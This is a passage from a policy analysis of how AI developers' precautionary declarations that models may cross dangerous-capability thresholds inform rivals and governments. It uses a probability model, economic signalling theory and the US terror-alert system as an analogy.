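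The safeguards also made Opus 4 harder for competitors to measure. If a rival sent it difficult biology questions, the filters would block some of them, and the rival could not always tell whether a poor score came from the model's limits or from the filters. Governments without early access had the same problem.

Anthropic planned to share its confidential list of worrying CBRN capabilities with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of its competitors. Those competitors may therefore have had another source of information, but it is unclear whether any of them saw the list.

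### What Anthropic's security statements told states

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security mainly against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that specifically target the company or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Perrigo reported for TIME that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers. The company aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

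Anthropic said it excluded such attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that a model under ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Its finding that Opus 4 was below ASL-4 fits that expectation. A state with a weapons programme already employs experts, so help that matters to a novice may be of little use to it.

A foreign government could draw several conclusions from these statements, with different degrees of support.

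| Inference | Basis |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 security did not have to stop a state that singled out Anthropic | Documented in Anthropic's policy |
| Anthropic thought such a state might succeed in stealing the weights | Close to what Perrigo reported |
| Anthropic expected Opus 4 to be of little help to state weapons programmes | Documented in the policy and system card |
| A stolen copy would run without Anthropic's filters | Reasoning, since the filters are separate models |
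| Theft would become harder once Anthropic adopted ASL-4 | Reasoning from Anthropic's stated aim |

Anthropic's argument for excluding states covers only one reason to steal the model. A government might want it for commercial or military purposes unrelated to CBRN weapons. The stolen copy might also reach novices, the people the CBRN-3 threshold concerns, if the government shared it or lost control of it.

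The statements probably did little to help a capable intelligence service, which could have read the policy before the release and would have assessed the company's defences itself. They may have been more useful to the US government, which could infer that a company on its territory held a model with possibly dangerous abilities and did not expect to keep it from a determined foreign state. That would be a reason to offer the company help.

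Google DeepMind wrote that its protections for Deep Think were in line with the second of five security levels defined by RAND, as its framework required for the CBRN level in question. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models that can help create novel chemical or biological weapons at roughly RAND's fourth level. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The recommendation and the promise appear in the same table, so a foreign government can see that Anthropic has promised less than it thinks the danger calls for. But the promise is a minimum, and the company's actual defences may be stronger.

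### When one developer's conduct changes another's safeguards

Developers also have reason to study each other's declarations because, under their own frameworks, competitors' behaviour can affect decisions about safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

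A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim

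Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a looser clause than OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival would pass a threshold, and it did not promise to stay more protective than that rival. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy, quotes the clause from that version, so it was not a reaction to the 2025 releases.

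The case for such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve less if attackers can use another company's model. Suppose ten people try to misuse a model in a year, and its safeguards stop nine. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, all nine could switch, and the safeguards would then have prevented nothing. But if four never switch, the safeguards still stop four attacks. The argument for relaxing safeguards therefore depends on how easily attackers can switch models and whether the rival's model is as capable.

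Google DeepMind expresses the same concern in the 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers provide similar protection.

These rules are hard to apply to a precautionary declaration. OpenAI's clause concerns systems that have High or Critical capability, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its own threshold. OpenAI could not have treated that declaration as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. In any case, OpenAI had no grounds for relaxing its safeguards, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of the protections on Opus 4.

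The declaration was more likely to encourage competitors to adopt matching safeguards. If a competitor's model gets results similar to those of Opus 4, the competitor knows that Anthropic could not clear its own model on such evidence, so critics can ask why the competitor is releasing its model without stricter protections. Perrigo reported that Kaplan thought Anthropic could improve safety practices across the industry if it constrained itself without an economic loss.

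The order of events is consistent with the Opus 4 declaration having influenced the later ones, but that influence is conjecture. OpenAI made its declaration eight weeks after Anthropic, Google followed two weeks later, and xAI had described its filters by late August. But several companies' models may have reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, and OpenAI had been forecasting a High model since February. OpenAI did borrow from competitors when it wrote its framework. It acknowledges that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

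Rivals could misread a developer's silence. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a powerful model, without publishing safety tests. A competitor might have concluded that a dangerous, unprotected model was already available and that its own safeguards no longer made much difference. But the silence did not show that Grok 4 had crossed a threshold or lacked safeguards, and a month later xAI described filters on all its products. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation guards against this mistake, whereas Anthropic's old clause set no standard of proof.

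Neither company appears to have used its clause. OpenAI would have had to announce the change. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that one situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue developing with weak protections, had not yet arisen.

In the policy published that month, Anthropic replaced its clause with three commitments:

- If it has a clear lead in developing "highly capable" models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
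- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" currently refers to models that greatly accelerate AI research, so only the last commitment clearly applies to biological weapons. That commitment gives competitors some influence, since a company that demonstrates a better and affordable filter can pressure Anthropic to match it. The second commitment gives influence to the least open developer. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one company that publishes nothing could release Anthropic from the obligation. This follows from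 the wording, and nobody has tested it yet.

If Anthropic cites the risks from competitors to justify going ahead when the industry-wide danger is high, it must also publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

### What the declarations did not reveal

A competitor hoping to copy the models would have learned little from the declarations. They did not disclose:

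- the detailed methods and data used in training
- the models' size and detailed architecture
- the most sensitive threat scenarios and test material
- the full abilities of models still in development

Companies withhold some details to prevent misuse and others to protect their business. OpenAI allows itself to redact its reports to protect intellectual property as well as safety. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic can do the same and bars outside reviewers from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Google's model card for Deep Think names the general type of architecture, but in its ordinary product description rather than in its CBRN finding.

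The declarations could still give a competitor hints. For example, a rival that saw OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent could try giving its own model better tools, even without knowing how OpenAI built the agent.

A declaration about a released model does not show foreign governments what unreleased models the developer has. In 2025, Anthropic expected that if it withheld a model from public release, it would probably share the test details with a US government body instead of publishing them. The US government could therefore have learned about a dangerous model before other governments or Anthropic's competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

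## Whether precaution makes a declaration less informative

A developer that declares a threshold crossed as a precaution gives the same label to models its tests found dangerous and to models its tests could not clear. Readers who see only the label cannot tell these apart, so precaution seems to make the label less informative. But a cautious developer withholds the label only from models it has cleared, which makes a missing label more reassuring.

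### The cases compared

| Model and date | Wording | Evidence published | Cost of the accompanying act | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "Cannot clearly rule out" | Scores and some cut-offs, including a trial with people | Filters that block some harmless questions, tighter security | Anyone can probe the filters; government institutes tested the model |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" | Scores, but no cut-offs for High | Monitoring and some blocked safe uses, partly in place already | Anyone can probe the safeguards; invited testers saw more |
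| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Could not rule it out | Mainly experts' estimates | Extra safeguards | Some outside testing |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Did not reach High | Comparison of retrained versions with o3 and other models | OpenAI could not recall the model if it was wrong | Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No "definitive evidence" | Scores, and the trigger for the label | Light, since users kept access by default | Government and private testers |
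| Astra, 7 August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" | No scores | Paused work, monitoring of all tool use | None reported |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | "Meets" the threshold | Scores and examples of working attacks | Restricted access to the strongest abilities | Software makers can confirm the flaws |

The companies described Opus 4, Deep Think and Astra (in August) in nearly the same words, but they published very different amounts of evidence. The wording is therefore a poor guide to how much an outsider can learn.

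The two definite claims, that gpt-oss was below High and that Astra met Critical, are also the easiest to check. This is more because one concerns an open-weight model and the other concerns software flaws than because neither was precautionary. OpenAI took a precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex and still explained what had triggered it.

A costly act can partly make up for missing evidence, as OpenAI's paused work on Astra did in August.

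### A numerical model of two rules

A simple model can separate the effect of precaution from these other differences. Its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new AI system is above the threshold. The developer tests the system and gets one of three results:

| Test result | Probability if above the threshold | Probability if below |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.60 | 0.05 |
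| Cannot rule out | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ruled out | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Under a strict rule, the developer declares only when the tests confirm the danger. The probability that the system is above the threshold and the developer declares it is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. The probability that the system is below the threshold and the developer declares anyway is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The total probability of a declaration is therefore 0.215. A declaration raises the chance of danger from 0.3 to 0.18 ÷ 0.215 = 0.84, while silence lowers it from 0.3 to 0.12 ÷ 0.785 = 0.15.

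Under a precautionary rule, the developer also declares when it cannot rule the danger out. The probability that a model is dangerous and declared becomes 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the probability that it is safe and declared becomes 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28, so the total probability of a declaration is 0.565. A declaration now raises the probability of danger from 0.3 to only 0.285 ÷ 0.565 = 0.50, but silence lowers it to 0.015 ÷ 0.435 = 0.03.

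Precaution therefore makes a declaration weaker evidence of danger, lowering its likelihood ratio from 12 to about 2.4. It also makes silence stronger evidence that a system is harmless. Silence is about 2.4 times as likely from a harmless system as from a dangerous one under the strict rule, and 12 times as likely under the precautionary rule.

One way to compare the rules as a whole is by how many bits of information each provides. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the chance of danger is *p*, the reader's uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits, or 0.88 bits at the starting value of 0.3. The information a rule provides is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty.

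| Rule | What the reader hears | Probability of hearing it | Chance of danger afterwards | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Declaration | 0.215 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Strict | Silence | 0.785 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Precautionary | Declaration | 0.565 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precautionary | Silence | 0.435 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| All results stated | "Confirmed" | 0.215 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| All results stated | "Cannot rule out" | 0.350 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
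| All results stated | "Ruled out" | 0.435 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The strict rule leaves an average uncertainty of 0.215 × 0.64 + 0.785 × 0.62, or about 0.62 bits, so it conveys 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 bits. The same calculation gives 0.22 bits for the precautionary rule and 0.34 bits if the developer states all three results.

The precautionary rule therefore conveys 0.12 bits less than a full statement. The strict rule conveys 0.08 bits less, because it gives the systems the developer could not clear the same label as those it cleared. About two-thirds of the precautionary rule's loss therefore comes from fitting three results into two labels, and the remaining 0.04 bits come from choosing it over the strict rule.

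A developer can restore the information lost through precaution by saying which test result led to the declaration, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in their system cards. In the probability model, a reader who knows only about the declaration should put the chance of danger at 0.50. A reader who learns from the system card that the test was inconclusive should lower that estimate to 0.30.

### When precaution is more informative

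The strict rule's small advantage depends on how often tests can confirm a danger. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4, for example, were much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it.

Suppose tests confirm a danger only a fifth as often as before, with a probability of 0.12 if the system is above the threshold and 0.01 if it is below. The cases that tests no longer confirm become "cannot rule out", and the probability of a rule-out does not change.

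| Rule | Original tests | Tests that rarely confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.26 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Precautionary | 0.22 bits | 0.22 bits |
| All results stated | 0.34 bits | 0.24 bits |

In the second column, the strict rule conveys almost nothing. A declaration is as convincing as before, but it is so rare that its absence lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger only from 0.30 to 0.28. The precautionary rule is unaffected because it depends only on whether the tests clear the system, and it conveys nearly everything the tests reveal. The second column probably resembles biology more closely. A strict rule is more informative in cybersecurity, where developers can test models on real software.

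Which rule is more informative also depends on the reader's starting belief. With the original tests, the two rules are equally informative to someone who starts at 50%, and precaution is more informative to anyone who starts higher.

The results for both rules depend on the reader knowing which one the developer follows. OpenAI's framework had no fixed rule for unsettled test results. Suppose a developer declares in half of unsettled cases, with no pattern that outsiders can detect. A declaration raises the chance of danger to 0.60, and silence lowers it to 0.11. With the original tests, seeing whether the developer declares conveys about 0.20 bits, less than under either fixed rule, so an unpredictable developer can be less informative than one that is always cautious.

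Measuring information in bits also doesn't account for how people will use it. The lecture notes *Lecture 2*, drawing on a 1973 paper by Demski about accounting standards, explain that whether precise good news or precise bad news is better depends on the decision. A regulator that inspects any system with more than a 60% chance of being dangerous would inspect after a strict declaration, which puts the chance at 84%, but not after a precautionary one, which puts it at 50%. An insurer that charges less when the chance is below 10% would lower its price after silence under the precautionary rule, where the chance is 3%, but not under the strict rule, where it is 15%.

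### Why an interested speaker might be vague

The numerical model assumes that developers follow their rules honestly. Economists have studied what happens when a speaker chooses its words to influence the listener.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. It shows that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist but confirms the theorem.

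For example, suppose the danger of an AI system lies anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability, and the public's concern matches its best estimate. The developer wants the public to be 10 points more concerned than the danger warrants, perhaps because it hopes for regulation. Exact reports would not be believable, since the developer would want to exaggerate every number. But two categories can work:

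- "Low" covers 0 to 30, and the public responds with a concern of 15.
- "High" covers 30 to 100, and the public responds with a concern of 65.

A developer whose system is at exactly 30 wants public concern to be 40. That is midway between the 15 that "Low" produces and the 65 that "High" produces, so it has no reason to prefer either label. Below 30 it prefers "Low" and above 30 it prefers "High", so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted to add 25 points or more, the public could not believe even these two labels.

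The "High" category in this example is wide, like that of a precautionary declaration. If the developer wanted outsiders to be less concerned, the dividing line would be at 70, and "High" would be narrow. A developer that benefits from alarm and one that is cautious may therefore choose similar categories, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the category alone.

The theory only partly fits real declarations. Crawford and Sobel assume that sending a message places no burden on the sender, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to apply safeguards to the models they labelled. The companies also wrote their categories before they had the results, and they publish some scores that rivals can compare with their own. The theory better explains why outsiders might doubt a developer's private estimate, such as a 20% chance that its model can help a novice, because they could not check it.

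### When silence is bad news

Other economists have assumed that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to two papers from 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't say how many are in it, buyers can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If the seller says there are "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does best to state the exact number.

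*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several facts about a product. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that any missing fact is unfavourable. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A reader of a system card that gives results for five out of twelve tests could reason the same way about the other seven.

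If this theory applied fully to AI developers, disclosure rules would hardly be necessary. A developer with a safe model would prove that it was safe, and everyone would assume the worst about developers that published nothing. Several of its assumptions fail:

- Apple sellers always want buyers to expect more apples. An AI developer wants customers to think its model is capable and regulators to think it is safe, so outsiders may not know which fact it would want to hide.
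- Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A developer that publishes no results may not have run the tests.
- Milgrom's buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders often do not know which tests a developer ran.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing. Publishing details about biological weapons could help an attacker, so a responsible developer also has a reason to withhold them.

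A declaration in cybersecurity can attract customers as well as regulators, and customers may take even a High rating in biology as a sign that a model is good at science. Silence in either field is therefore hard to interpret, because the company may fear regulation or may just have a weak model.

The theory works best when outsiders can verify the good news. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss nearly meets this condition, since anyone can test the model. If a company releases open weights and says nothing about dangerous abilities, readers have more reason to be suspicious, because the company could have made a claim that others could confirm.

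### Choosing what the tests can reveal

A developer can influence its audience even if it honestly reports every result, because it also chooses the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this choice through the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially put the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3, the same figure as in the numerical model above. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

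With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. Convicting is her best response even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

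The precautionary rule has almost the same effect. It produces declarations for 95% of dangerous systems and 40% of harmless ones, so a reader who sees a declaration would put the chance of danger at 50%. A developer that wanted regulation, and expected governments to act once that chance reached 50%, might therefore choose much the same tests and rules as a cautious developer. This means the design of a precautionary rule cannot show whether the warnings serve a company's interests.

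A developer that wants its model to seem safe may gain nothing from informative tests. If the public treats a model as safe whenever it puts the chance of danger below 50%, and its estimate starts at 30%, the developer already has what it wants. This may be one reason some companies publish so little.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the audience cannot be misled on average because it knows how the tests work. Under the precautionary rule, it puts the probability that a system is dangerous at 0.50 after a declaration and 0.03 after silence. Weighted by how often each occurs, these beliefs average 0.30, the true share of dangerous systems. Readers who misunderstand the rule can be misled on average. Suppose a reader takes every precautionary declaration as a confirmation, as Fortune (2025) did in its headline, and so puts the probability at 0.84 after a declaration and 0.15 after silence.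 Over many systems, this reader's beliefs would average 0.54 instead of 0.30.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result after seeing it. In their example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. AI developers withhold some scores and summarise others, so they can influence what outsiders learn both when they choose the tests and when they report the results.

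### The US colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System to warn the public using five broad levels, from green (low risk) to red (severe).

Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) reports that the US terrorism alert level never fell below yellow, the middle level, between the system's introduction and mid-2007. It rose to orange eight times. None of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, and only one had a public connection to later arrests. A warning that is always in force cannot help people tell a dangerous month from a safe one. Anthropic's CB-1 label has a similar weakness now that every new model receives it.

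The government also published no explicit criteria for the levels, although an earlier federal plan had described the intelligence that would trigger each one. The levels combined the probability of an attack with its severity, so people could not tell whether orange meant a likely attack or a devastating one. In August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. Critics similarly accuse AI developers of using warnings as marketing, but the developers have at least published definitions and some of their evidence.

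A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it. At worst, there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence", in words quoted by Security Debrief. The task force's members agreed that the system needed reform but disagreed about whether to keep the colours.

In April 2011 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that a new system would replace the colour-coded terrorism alerts and give "more detailed and more complete information", according to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011). The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter* quotes her complaint that the colour system "had no natural way to be reduced" when a threat passed. The new system had only two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a more specific one.

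The stricter rule had its own drawback, because it gave the public little information. In May 2015, Taylor Grossman reported in *The Problem of Warning* that the new system had issued no warnings since it began. Issuing none may have been the right decision, since officials seldom have specific information about an attack that they cannot act on themselves. The strict rule in the numerical model also gives little information when tests rarely confirm a danger.

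### The reply that labels exist to trigger safeguards

A developer could reply that this misses the purpose of its labels, which is to determine which models get stronger protection. Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, contrasts the colour alerts with the US military's DEFCON levels, which specify what each unit should do when the level changes. The colours were not tied to specific actions, and people were "left to worry". ASL-3 and High are closer to DEFCON because they commit the company to particular safeguards.

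For safeguards, the numerical model supports this reply. Compared with the strict rule, the precautionary rule would reduce the share of dangerous systems without the extra protection from 40% to 5%, but it would raise the share of harmless systems with that protection from 5% to 40%. When a test is unsettled, the chance of danger is still 0.30, so effective safeguards are worthwhile if the harm they would prevent is more than about 3.3 times their cost (1 ÷ 0.30). The harm from a weapon that could start a pandemic would easily exceed that threshold.

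But the need for safeguards does not justify a vague announcement. A company has only two options when it decides whether to apply a set of protections, but it can describe three test results by adding a sentence. The companies also intended the labels for outsiders. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help create agreement about risk, and the governments and rivals it wanted to persuade needed to know how sure it was.

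The two purposes are also linked in practice. Shapiro and Cohen point out that the US government could not order states and private companies to protect themselves, so it had to persuade them that the alerts were worth acting on. An AI developer can apply its own filters without persuading anyone, but it needs public confidence if it wants other developers to follow or customers to accept refusals and delays.

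### Ways to make declarations clearer

The easiest improvement is to state the test result separately from the safeguards. For example, a developer could write "ASL-3 protections apply; test result unsettled". OpenAI's two statements about Astra came close to this. In the numerical model, stating the result raises the information in a precautionary declaration from 0.22 to 0.34 bits without changing how any system is protected. The result would be most useful as part of the label, because journalists and officials often repeat the label without the caveat that accompanies it.

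Developers could also state how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. The hedges they use now do not show whether their confidence has changed. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card explained the High rating of the model's reasoning version in almost the same sentence the company had used for ChatGPT agent. Words such as "low" do not solve this, because people understand them differently. The American Psychological Association raised that objection to the colour alerts, and it applies equally to the terms in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

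A stated probability that a model has crossed the threshold would be harder to misread than a declaration, but it would also be hard to check. Weather forecasters become credible because people can compare their forecasts with the weather over many days. For most AI models, nobody learns whether the threshold was really crossed, and a developer could adjust its number to suit its interests, as Crawford and Sobel's theory would predict. Published estimates from several people inside the company and several outside it would be more convincing than a single figure, particularly if the outsiders had seen the confidential results.

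A second improvement would be to promise a new evaluation by a certain date. Anthropic promised further evaluation of Opus 4 in *Activating ASL3 Protections* but gave no deadline. Alternatively, a declaration could expire unless the developer renewed it. Under the National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colour alerts, alerts expired after two weeks unless the government continued them. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that the Secretary could amend, extend or cancel an alert before then.

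For an AI model, the claim should expire while the safeguards stay in place, because removing filters by default would be dangerous. By the deadline, the developer would have to publish what it had learned and say whether the result was still unsettled. Two weeks would be far too short in biology, where the laboratory trial with novices took more than a year. About a year would be more realistic, although the model might have several successors by then. A deadline would be most useful for an open-weight model or one that remains in wide use.

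Re-evaluation also works only if the new tests differ from the old ones. In the numerical model, a second, independent round of testing would leave only 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of systems unsettled. Repeating a quiz on which models already score near the maximum would settle almost nothing. A developer could therefore say in advance which new evidence it expects and which result would change its conclusion. If it only repeated the same statement every year, the label would become permanent.

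Readers may also not believe the developer, and outside confirmation could help with that. Independent testers with confidential access could confirm whether the results were positive, negative or unsettled without publishing anything that would help an attacker. They could also state whether the developer set its cut-offs before seeing the scores. Such checks would bring declarations closer to the conditions Grossman and Milgrom assume, because a developer with good results could prove that it had them, and readers would have more reason to distrust one that refused to be checked.

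Outside testers who only confirm the developer's account cannot make weak tests stronger. If five organisations agree that a result is unsettled, readers can be more confident that the developer is honest, but not that the model is dangerous. The testers must also be free to disagree in public, which is harder if the developer pays them and controls their access.

Grossman's work on warranties suggests another way to support a claim that outsiders cannot check. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee it against breakdowns. Similarly, a developer could offer a large reward to anyone who showed that a model it had cleared was above the threshold. This could work for open-weight models and in cybersecurity, where outsiders can demonstrate an ability on test systems. It would be unwise in biology,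 because people might do dangerous experiments to win the reward. Confidential tests by a government institute would be a safer way to confirm the claim there.
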